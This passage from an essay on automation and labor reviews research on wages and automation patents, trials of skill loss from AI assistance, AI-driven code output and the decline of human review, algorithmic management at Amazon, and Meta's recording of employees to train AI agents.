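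Hémous and colleagues found that when the low-skill wages their customers paid rose by 1 percent, firms filed 2 to 5 percent more automation patents about two years later. Higher wages for college graduates had the opposite effect, presumably because automated machines need people to program and maintain them. Neither wage change clearly affected the same firms' other machinery patents, so it is unlikely that growing markets simply encouraged all kinds of invention.

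Germany's Hartz reforms provide further support for the result. Between 2003 and 2005 they made low-skill labor cheaper, partly by cutting long-term unemployment benefits and deregulating temporary work. Hémous and colleagues compared firms outside Germany that varied in how much they depended on the German market. Between 2005 and 2010, automation patents grew 27 percent less for a firm with a tenth of its market in Germany than for a firm with none. The gap began to close after 2010, so the effect may have been temporary, although the recession makes those years hard to interpret.

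Labor can also become scarce or plentiful without any conflict at work. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries with aging populations adopted more robots and filed more patents for robots and numerical control. Hémous and colleagues compared their own results with this earlier study and roughly calculated that it implied 3.9 percent more robot adoption and 1.5 percent more patents for a 1 percent rise in relative blue-collar wages. The economist Ethan Lewis found that American plants adopted less automation where immigration had increased the supply of low-skill workers.

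These studies are good evidence against technological determinism, since a labor law in one country changed what engineers in other countries invented. They are weaker evidence that employers automate to gain power over workers. A Japanese toolmaker that responds to German wages has no stake in who runs a German workshop, and an aging population raises wages without strikes. The studies also concern machinery that mostly replaces less educated workers. Hémous and colleagues leave to later research whether rising pay for highly educated people encouraged the development of AI.

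### Automation aimed at well-paid jobs

Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, for example because a union bargained for higher pay. Economists call the difference a rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms have the most reason to automate these jobs, even when doing so wastes resources.

Suppose a machinist earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 in any other job, and a machine can do the same work for $27. If the firm buys the machine, its owner gains $3 an hour and the machinist loses $10. The economy as a whole loses $7 an hour, because the machine costs $27 and frees labor worth only $20 elsewhere.

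To look for this effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated the share of each group's work that automation took over between 1980 and 2016, using the growth of robots, software and specialized machinery in 49 industries and each group's share of the routine jobs in those industries. They then compared changes in pay within each group. If automation had removed mainly the jobs that paid a rent, the group's better-paid members should have lost more than its worst-paid, who had no rent to lose.

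Acemoglu and Restrepo found that for every additional 10 percent of a group's work that firms automated, wages fell by about 16 percent in the lower part of the group's pay range and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles, relative to less affected groups. At the very top, wages fell about as much as at the bottom, perhaps because firms could not automate some of the best jobs. They estimate that the jobs lost had paid about 35 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere.

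They attribute 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between groups since 1980 to automation, including 10 percentage points due to lost rents. Cost savings from automation raised productivity by about 3 percent over the whole period, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain. These last figures depend on the model as well as the data. The model assumes that rents do not shrink when a machine threatens a job, but a union might accept lower pay to keep its members employed.

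Dizikes (2026), in the MIT News article *Study*, describes firms as specifically trying to remove some workers' extra pay. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms do not need this aim. They compare the cost of a machine with the cost of a worker and choose the cheaper. They would still automate the $30 job if the machinist earned $30 everywhere, and they do not need to know how much of the wage is a rent.

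### Control and cost in adoption data

A strong union usually raises pay and limits what managers can tell workers to do. Managers who want lower costs and managers who want more control therefore both have a reason to automate unionized jobs. Both would also want to replace workers who strike often or set their own pace. Economists who know only what firms paid their workers and which machines they bought can't tell which motive a manager had.

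In some jobs, the employer's aims of gaining control and cutting wages overlap almost completely. Acemoglu and Restrepo give efficiency wages as one reason for rents. With an efficiency wage, an employer pays extra because supervisors can't watch the work closely and a worker with a good job will be careful not to lose it. A machine that sets the pace makes this extra pay unnecessary, so the employer gets more control and a lower wage bill from the same purchase.

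Evidence that a machine lowered productivity doesn't settle the question either. Acemoglu told Dizikes that "you can reduce costs while reducing productivity," and the machinist's job at $30 an hour is an example. McCormick's bad castings and General Electric's retreat from its pilot program would be better evidence of a wish for control if the surviving figures showed that they reduced profit.

Acemoglu and Restrepo separated two other explanations that predict the same purchases. Firms have the same financial reason to automate a well-paid job whether the high pay compensates for danger or unpleasantness or includes a rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a 1977 survey of working conditions to remove the part of pay that compensated for bad conditions, and the estimated rent in automated jobs fell from 37 percent to 28 percent.

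Researchers could try something similar for control. The 1977 survey also covered autonomy, which Acemoglu and Restrepo combined with hours, benefits and other attractions of a job. Many people will accept lower pay for more freedom at work, so employers would have less reason to automate such jobs if they cared only about cost, and more if they wanted control. Researchers would have to account for jobs with a lot of autonomy often being harder to automate.

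Aurich and Dittmar found that strikes preceded textile patents even after they controlled for wages. Their result suggests that employers wanted something besides lower pay rates. But strikes stop production, so employers who wanted only to avoid that loss also had reason to want machines that could run without the strikers.

The clearest evidence that managers wanted control would be more cases like the one Kuhn described at Ford, where managers rejected a cheaper method that left decisions to workers. To find such cases, researchers would need records of the offers that firms turned down and managers' estimates of savings, written before the purchase, but adoption statistics normally include only the machines that firms bought.

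Researchers could also study whether managers lock the controls of a CNC machine after buying it, since the machine costs about the same either way. Suppose workers at some plants vote to join a union and their pay does not change. If managers there lock the controls more often than managers at similar plants, even though locking them causes more scrap and idle time, a lower wage bill can't be the immediate reason. The managers might still be trying to weaken the union before it asks for a raise.

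## Trials and clinical studies of skill loss from using AI

Unlike the machine-shop studies, which looked at the skill a job requires, most recent studies of AI measure the skill a worker has. They test whether someone whose job stays much the same becomes less able to do it alone. This can happen to someone who stops practicing, or to a beginner who never learns. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the decay of a skill that somebody already had. In its explanation, as in the drift account, each decision to delegate may be reasonable, but the skill wears away as the decisions add up.

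Using AI might cause people to lose skill even without the job redesign that Braverman blamed for such losses. Researchers can test this by giving AI to some people at random and then testing everyone's skills without it, which nobody did with machine tools. But in such a trial the researcher, rather than an employer, decides which tool people get, how long they have and what they are paid for.

### Programmers learning with an assistant

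In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had the instructions, web search and at most 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

In Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers learning a software library, those with AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz and those without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the research. AI did not make people significantly faster, although four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time and nobody with it did. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about debugging. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and Shen and Tamkin think people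 learned the library by fixing their errors. The result is awkward for companies that want humans to check code written by AI, because checking code requires debugging skill.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four programmers let it write everything, finished in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 percent. Seven asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors, which took 22 minutes, and scored 65 percent. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and scored 86 percent. Four kept asking it to find or check their mistakes, and they were the slowest and had the lowest scores, averaging 24 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the high scorers may have been more curious to begin with.

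Shen and Tamkin told the programmers in this trial to finish as fast as they could and paid each a flat $150. Anyone who stopped to study an explanation therefore earned less per hour, though nobody wanted the programmers to learn less. Many people in the early pilot studies, however, chose to use AI even though the researchers had forbidden it. In one pilot, 35 percent of the group assigned to work without AI used it, and in the next about 25 percent did, despite explicit warnings.

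Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a loss in unaided performance after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. They ran three trials with a total of 1,222 people. Some participants had an assistant that already held the answer to each problem. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first trial, on fractions, the AI group solved 57 percent of these and the control group 74 percent. Part of that gap was probably an artifact, because the researchers had dropped people who solved too few of the early problems, and AI could help weak participants avoid being dropped. When they used a pretest instead, the gap shrank to 71 percent for the AI group against 77 percent for the control group. In the third trial, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 percent.

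In the second trial, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, so prior skill is unlikely to explain the difference, though participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

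Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but a test taken minutes after the assistant was removed is weak evidence for so large a claim. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about institutions that no longer need people, and it could be right even if everyone kept their skills. The trials do support a smaller part of the drift account, because most of the AI group gave up practice without being asked to. But they had little reason to practice, since their pay didn't depend on right answers and they had no use for fractions after the session.

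### People who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test immediately afterwards, students without access to AI averaged 56.3 percent, and those with access scored 7.2 points higher. A week later, when nobody had AI, the group given access was still 3.9 points ahead.

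Most of the students who used AI had it explain things, while about 9 percent had it do the work. They handed in better essays than the control group in the first session, but a week later, when they wrote without AI, their essays were no better.

It isn't clear why these students gained and Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost. Recalling facts about gene editing is a different kind of learning from working with code, and the two groups also had different instructions. Contractor and Reyes told the students that their main task was to learn and that their pay depended on how well they did. Students who spent less of their time writing spent more of it reading and searching. The programmers were told to hurry, so they had good reason to move on to the next task. The two trials differ in too many ways to show how much the instructions mattered.

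The design of the tool can also change the result. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes a 2025 trial in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, in which unrestricted AI improved students' performance during practice but lowered their later scores without it. A tutor that guided students instead of solving the problem largely removed the harm. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that users of a system built for teaching learned 0.56 standard deviations more than users of a plain assistant, although the margin of error runs from 0.10 to 1.05. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), assistants that withhold answers have prevented losses in earlier studies but have not yet left people better off than those who worked without AI. Schools partly determine how their pupils use AI when they choose between these systems and an ordinary chatbot.

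Results for adults doing professional work are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a finding by Autor and colleagues that a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group did data science tasks better with AI than without it. Shen and Tamkin report that, in research on such consultants, the ability disappeared when the assistant was taken away. The consultants had never been data scientists, so they had not lost a skill. In a 2024 experiment, Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people while they had it, but detected no loss or gain afterwards.

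### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

It is harder to test in an hour whether AI can erode a skill that someone has practiced for decades. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021, the centers introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

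In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. The centers belonged to a randomized trial that turned the AI on or off automatically according to the date. This randomization allows a fair comparison only between examinations with and without AI in the later period, when the rates were 25.3 and 22.4 percent. The fall from 28.4 percent is an ordinary before-and-after comparison.

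*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections to the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. The patients differed between the two periods, nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, and the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. The decline the study reported remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

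Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised a different objection in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have missed adenomas because they were busier. If so, the study is evidence about the pace of work, a subject labor historians study, rather than reliance on AI. But the rise may overstate the extra work, because the figures don't include screening examinations. Poland had suspended its screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, whose examinations replaced the screening ones.

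The doctors could not decide when the AI ran, so they were not choosing it for convenience, and no one wanted them to get worse. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had thought there might be a small effect but were surprised by the size of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 31.9 percent of patients before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the last rate was no better than the first. For the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent. The margin of error for this group excludes a fall as steep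 as the main Polish estimate, though the Norwegian study counted polyps by size, not confirmed adenomas.

Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, in which case it looks more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill. But the Norwegian doctors also had many more months to improve, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady, has the same weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the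 Polish study.

### Convenience, deadlines and price

None of these studies describes anyone who set out to make people less skilled, and it is hard to see who would have gained. A hospital wants its doctors to find adenomas, and a software company needs somebody who can tell when the code is wrong. Where people lose skill because they use AI for convenience, this fits autonomous drift better than managerial control. A defender of the labor-process view could answer that a worker who can't work without the company's software is easier to replace, so some employers may welcome the loss. That is plausible, but experiments in which researchers provide the software can't show it.

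The labor-process argument is stronger on the conditions under which people come to rely on AI. Shen and Tamkin warn that deadlines and organizational pressure may lead junior programmers to put finishing quickly ahead of learning. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the link between time pressure and reliance as well enough established to check a new measure of reliance against it. If the measure works, programmers given one hour for a task should score higher than those given four.

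In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles, worth one point each, by putting six objects in the right order. In the middle phase, some participants could ask a simulated AI to reveal the place of one object, for a deduction of 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. The low-deduction group asked for help about twice as often. Between the first and last phases, both without AI, people who had never had access improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, the high-deduction group by 1.66 and the low-deduction group by 1.32. These differences would not pass the usual test of statistical significance. At the end, the low-deduction group was as accurate as the others but clearly slower.

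Wu and colleagues found that how often people asked for help did not predict their improvement, after controlling for how long they had worked on a puzzle before asking. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants requested AI advice less often when they were paid for right answers. Employers set similar incentives when they choose whether to reward speed or understanding.

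In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision, in either 10 or 30 minutes. People who had AI from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but with 30 minutes, those who began on their own wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. A short deadline can thus make early reliance on AI sensible. But the extra 20 minutes did very little for people who had AI from the start. If the same is true at work, employees will not learn much more when employers relax deadlines but leave the assistant available, which is a point in favor of drift.

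### A trial that could separate the two

Zhi and colleagues tested what people wrote and remembered, not whether they could later do a new task without help. A trial of skill loss would have to vary both access to AI and the terms of work, then test all participants without AI months later. A company could randomly assign its new programmers to four groups, with or without AI, and with either tight deadlines or several paid hours a week for learning.

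If AI lowered later unaided scores by 15 points under tight deadlines and by 12 points when people had paid time to learn, convenience would explain most of the loss, and more generous employers could do little about it. If the figures were 15 and 3, most of the loss would depend on conditions that managers control. The AI users have to be compared with programmers who worked under the same deadline without AI, because hurry alone may prevent people from learning. Another group could set its own rules for using AI, to test whether workers with that power protect their skills.

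The company would need patience, and it would have to check that the groups without AI weren't using it, given what happened in the pilot studies. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. Companies' usage records cover that scale but don't show what anyone learned. For experienced doctors, Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order.

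Even a clear result would not show why managers set tight deadlines. They may want cheaper labor or more control, or they may fear a faster competitor. Researchers could test whether cost is the main reason by offering to pay a random selection of firms for the training hours, including the output lost while people study. If managers still refused, cost could not be their main reason.

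## Observation of who directs AI at work and for what purpose

Researchers chose the tools, deadlines and pay in the trials, but employers usually choose them at work, so Noble's questions about numerical control (NC) apply again: who made the decision, what alternatives they had, who gained, and what happened once people used the machine. Researchers can now see what happens in use far better than Noble could, because AI tools log who uses them and how much. Motives are harder to find because few companies have opened their files, and much of the evidence about what managers intended comes from leaks and lawsuits.

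### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure given in the email was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it adds the change to the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the unnamed company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for as much AI as its developers wanted to use.

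The developers reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. But the order had little immediate effect. Once He and colleagues accounted for individual developers' adoption of AI, output was only about 10 percent higher after June 2025.

To measure the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to coworkers whose use had not changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12 percent at first and kept growing with use. By their preferred estimate, it reached about one and a half times its earlier level by April 2026. Two other methods gave an average gain of only 14 to 18 percent, which could be due to chance, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that builds up over time.

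The order still mattered, because most developers began using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, in the wave of adoption that followed. Others had started using another tool, Cursor, before anyone set a target, and were already far more productive than their colleagues. Another 113 developers faced the same target but used neither tool during the period. The technology officer decided that the company would pursue AI, but developers largely decided when to start using it and how much. Some employers give employees less choice. He and colleagues mention that the online-shopping company Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

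Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, though a target like this tempts people to do so. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers worked somewhat more, on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The largest change was in code review, which the target did not mention. Other developers normally read a pull request before it becomes part of the product. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. As a result, about nine times as many pull requests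 went without human review. The share on which a human reviewer left a comment also fell, from about 39 to about 21 percent.

This looks a lot like drift, and like Christiano's worry about measures that improve while what they are meant to track gets worse. The technology officer had asked for more code, and a few months later people were reading a smaller share of it. But the company also made decisions along the way. Late in the period, it began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which somebody had to set up and permit. He et al. worked from logs, so they can't say who did this or whether anyone argued against it. The company could instead have done what they recommend to other firms, which is to set targets for how much code people review as well as how much they produce, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Neither step needed new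 technology.

The shift has not yet done visible harm. Developers did not withdraw a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to fix a bug soon after an AI-written change than to add a feature. Both measures would miss faults that take months to appear.

### More code than software

It is hard to tell whether the company gained, because He and colleagues could not measure what the additional code was worth to customers. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

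A broader study suggests that much of the extra code never reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that write code in conversation with the developer, and agents that work alone. The first generation raised the number of saved changes by 40 percent, the first two together by 140 percent, and all three by 180 percent. But according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, developers with these tools started only 50 percent more projects and made only 30 percent more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use.

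They attribute this to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that if AI became 10 percent cheaper relative to human work, firms would use only about 2.5 percent more of it relative to human work. Because AI can't easily replace the people at the slow stages, speeding up the fast stage brings limited returns.

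An executive who counts pull requests is therefore measuring the stage at which AI helps most. Managers at General Electric's Lynn plant made a similar mistake with tape time, which operators could raise while making fewer parts. The software developers seem to have done real work, but the pull request count they were asked to raise could double without customers getting twice as much.

### How software supervises work

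Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some of a manager's job, such as handing out tasks or judging how well people do them. *Algorithmic Management* credits the sociologist Kellogg and colleagues with dividing it into direction, evaluation and discipline. As Qin and Cheon note, Richard Edwards had already named these as the three elements of any system of control at work, so the software fits easily into labor-process theory.

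The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes the widest evidence, a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey covered fifteen uses of software, including scheduling shifts, assigning clients, monitoring the speed of work or the tone of a phone call, setting targets, and rewarding or punishing performance. In the United States, 90 percent of managers said their firms used software in at least one of these fifteen ways, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan.

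These figures need some care. The definition includes software that only collects data about workers, so an electronic record of working hours could count, and many of the tools use no AI. The differences between countries are more informative than the totals:

| Type of tool | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructs workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitors workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
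| Evaluates workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |

European firms fairly often use software to instruct workers but much less often use it to evaluate them. Firms without any of these tools most often cited cost as their reason for not adopting them. The second most common reason was staff resistance, except in the United States, where it was a lack of skills. The OECD also mentions regulation and consultation with workers as possible reasons for the pattern. Companies in all these countries can buy similar software, so technology alone can't easily explain the gap in evaluation tools, although Japan's lower figures partly reflect a less digital economy.

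In a warehouse, the three functions happen together. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports a two-year study of Amazon's fulfillment centers, based on interviews with 16 workers and on workers' online discussions. A worker starts by scanning the barcode on a badge, which identifies who is working at that station. Every item, shelf and container also has a barcode. The system measures the time between scans and turns it into a rate, which some workers can see on a screen all day. One packer said she had about five seconds to put a box together.

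If the scans stop for more than three to five minutes, the system records "time off task" and the worker has to explain the gap to a manager. One worker said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal. Another said that reaching 99.6 percent of the required rate counted as underperformance if the manager saw no excuse. When a conveyor breaks down, the lost time can still count against the workers beside it, much as operators at Lynn had to answer for time that the tape had not allowed for.

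But managers do much of this supervision. Scanners can't track work such as restocking stations or training new staff, so managers or the workers enter that time by hand. Managers also decide whether to believe a worker's explanation, and several workers thought being on good terms with them helped. Some managers edit the records to make themselves look better, since Amazon judges them partly on packages handled per hour of labor. If a shift handles 10,000 packages in 500 hours, the rate is 20 an hour, and hiding 50 of those hours raises it to about 22.

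Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how often any of this happens at Amazon, but studies elsewhere also find managers exercising control alongside the software. Nataraj (2025), in *Technology and the labour process*, drew on 74 interviews, mainly with employees of Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart in Bangalore, and found digital control used together with direct human supervision. Stani (2026), in *If you work like this again, you're out*, studied an industry that employs mostly migrants. Managers there used recorded performance to push people to work faster, threatening some with dismissal and offering others the prospect of a permanent job. The threat came from the managers' power to decide whether insecure workers stayed, not from the recording itself.

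Workers do not always object to instructions from software. UCLA Anderson Review reports that in a 2019 experiment with 50 workers at an Alibaba warehouse in China, algorithmic management brought large productivity gains without alienating the staff. The workers were paid by the hour, so picking more items did not automatically raise their pay. In *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of research since 2015, Lu (2026) concludes that such systems redistribute discretion unevenly, so asking whether they empower or control workers is too simple. A nurse, for instance, might welcome software that draws up a fair roster but resent software that times her visits to patients.

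### Managers who overrule the software

Amazon has also been testing software on its warehouse managers. The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks summarized documents obtained by Business Insider in *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). According to the documents, one system rechecks staffing about every three minutes and identifies people to move to busier spots. The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labor and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the planners were probably counting wages. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

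Many Amazon warehouse managers ignored the software's advice, and some asked engineers to switch the automation off. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of a later Business Insider report, describes managers who thought a warehouse changed too fast for the software to understand it. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* quotes a manager who asked on the company's messaging system whether the software knew that a tall, heavy man he knew was better at chasing packages than a small 67-year-old woman.

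People at headquarters instead wrote that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model. They also complained that they could not measure the software's accuracy while managers kept overriding it. One planning document read, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." Amazon replied that the reports were inaccurate. It said that it was testing the tools at a few sites, that managers still made the final decisions, and that some of the quoted views came from an early planning document.

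This is close to the kind of evidence that Noble wanted. Amazon's planners had two workable ways to use the same software, either to advise managers or to bind them, and some planners wrote down why they preferred to bind them. Their reasons were cost and accuracy, but both required taking judgment away from the people on site. This is the separation of conception from execution, except that here judgment moves from a warehouse's managers to the planners and engineers above them, so a theory that "management" wants control needs to specify which managers.

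The local managers had sensible as well as self-interested reasons to resist the algorithm. Amazon's documents mention overstaffing and hidden hours, and a manager with spare people has an easier day, so the planners could reasonably suspect that some objections were excuses. Nobody outside the company can tell how often the managers were right, because the leaked material does not compare the results of following the algorithm's advice with the results of refusing it.

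According to his biography on Amazon's website, software engineer Jatin Kamnani built a labor-planning platform that now serves more than 100 sorting centers in North America and is moving the organization toward "fully autonomous, 'hands-off-the-wheel' planning." If that happens, there may be nobody on site who decides how many people work a shift, but the company's engineers and executives will still have chosen that arrangement.

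### Recording office workers to train agents

In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it would record how they used their computers. The recordings would include mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, and Meta wanted them to train AI agents, which operate software on a person's behalf (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI*).

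Meta's management was clearly responsible for using employees' data to train AI. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes an internal memo from Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, who described a future in which agents would "primarily do the work" while employees would direct and review them. When someone asked how to opt out, Bosworth said nobody could on a company laptop. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews. In the same week, it confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave another 6,000 positions unfilled.

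The method resembles record-playback, since both start with a skilled person doing the job in the usual way. But record-playback needed a machinist again for each new part, whereas Meta's recordings were meant to teach a model how people use computers in general. If that succeeds, the model can do tasks that nobody recorded, and the company will have much less need for the people it recorded. This matters for histories that treat record-playback as the machinist's alternative to NC, because recording protected workers only as long as each recording was of limited use.

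Taylor had wanted the machinist's knowledge of metals and cutting speeds, whereas Meta was recording some of the least skilled parts of its engineers' jobs, because its models had already learned much of the rest elsewhere. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta told its staff AI already excelled at research and coding but was still poor at things like choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

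Employees worried about passwords, immigration papers and credit card numbers, and some feared that they were training their replacements. By June more than 1,500 had signed a petition. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* reports that the company gave them a button to pause the recording for up to half an hour and let them request an exemption, on terms it did not spell out. Opponents called this inadequate, and the petition passed 1,800 names.

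Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the recorded data, including private conversations. Meta paused the program around June 22, when *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company* (Washenko, 2026) was published. Two months later it was still suspended, and according to Business Standard, Meta has said that participation would be optional if the program came back. Meta has not said whether it used any of the data. The order of events suggests that the leak stopped the recording and that the petition alone had won only the half-hour pause, although pressure from 1,800 angry employees may also have led Meta to act on the leak faster.

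Meta could have asked for volunteers, as it now says it would, or paid contractors to produce the recordings. In 2025 it had spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, a company built on collecting such data from contractors. It never installed the tool in Europe, where privacy law and worker protections forbid this kind of tracking. A defender of the drift account could reply that Meta could spare its European staff because it was recording its American ones, and that a company with no recordings at all might fall behind. Platformer expects other companies to install similar systems because they have already used most of the easily obtained human writing. One company's experience can't confirm this forecast about competition.

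### Bargaining over the systems

Meta's employees had a petition but no contract that obliged the company to negotiate. Amazon has tracked where its workers might organize to get one. *Amazon's Organizing Map* (Press, 2026) describes internal documents made public through a labor case in British Columbia. The company gave its warehouses a "Labor Continuity Score" from 100 to 900, with lower scores meaning a higher risk of organizing. The highest-risk group included warehouses where workers were already signing union cards. A spreadsheet listed complaints at each site. At Rock Tavern, New York, they included pay, time off in bad weather, and shortages of harnesses, scanners and batteries.

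Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026) reports on another document from proceedings between Amazon and the Canadian union Unifor. The document, apparently a training manual for Amazon's leaders, describes a tool called Atlas for tracking "internal or external labour threats" in Britain, the United States and Canada. The GMB, a British union, accuses Amazon of using AI to spy on workers. The scores that Press describes rank warehouses rather than individual people, and a company could use a list of complaints to address them as well as to fight a union.

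These papers have an advantage over most of Noble's interviews as evidence of motive, because the company produced them at the time for its own use. They show that Amazon wanted early warning of unions, but not that it bought scanners or staffing software to defeat them. The savings projected for the staffing software would be reason enough to buy it.

Where workers are meant to have a say, firms often consult them late or consult somebody else instead. Almost two-thirds of managers in the OECD survey said their firms consulted workers or their representatives about algorithmic management. But TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, points out in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that these consultations mainly involved managers. TUAC also cites Nordic evidence that the software does less harm where workers have substantial influence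 over company decisions.

Surveys published by FEPS, a European policy foundation, partly support this. In Norway, Hilde Nagell found that workers under algorithmic management reported less autonomy, heavier workloads, lower trust and more stress, but that much depended on workplace conditions. In Finland, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them or felt they could influence decisions about algorithms. Workplaces with good relations may have introduced gentler software, so the surveys can't prove that influence reduced the harm. Still, in the 1970s Norway's metalworkers examined new systems before managers installed them, and the recent findings are consistent with what Noble saw at Kongsberg.

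Workers also need to know when to intervene. *Between control and participation*, a case study of a logistics company, divides the introduction of such a system into setting its goals, producing the data and analyzing it. Managers, engineers, data scientists and workers all negotiate over these stages. Workers who object only after receiving their first bad score have missed the negotiation over what the score should measure.

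### Reasons other than control

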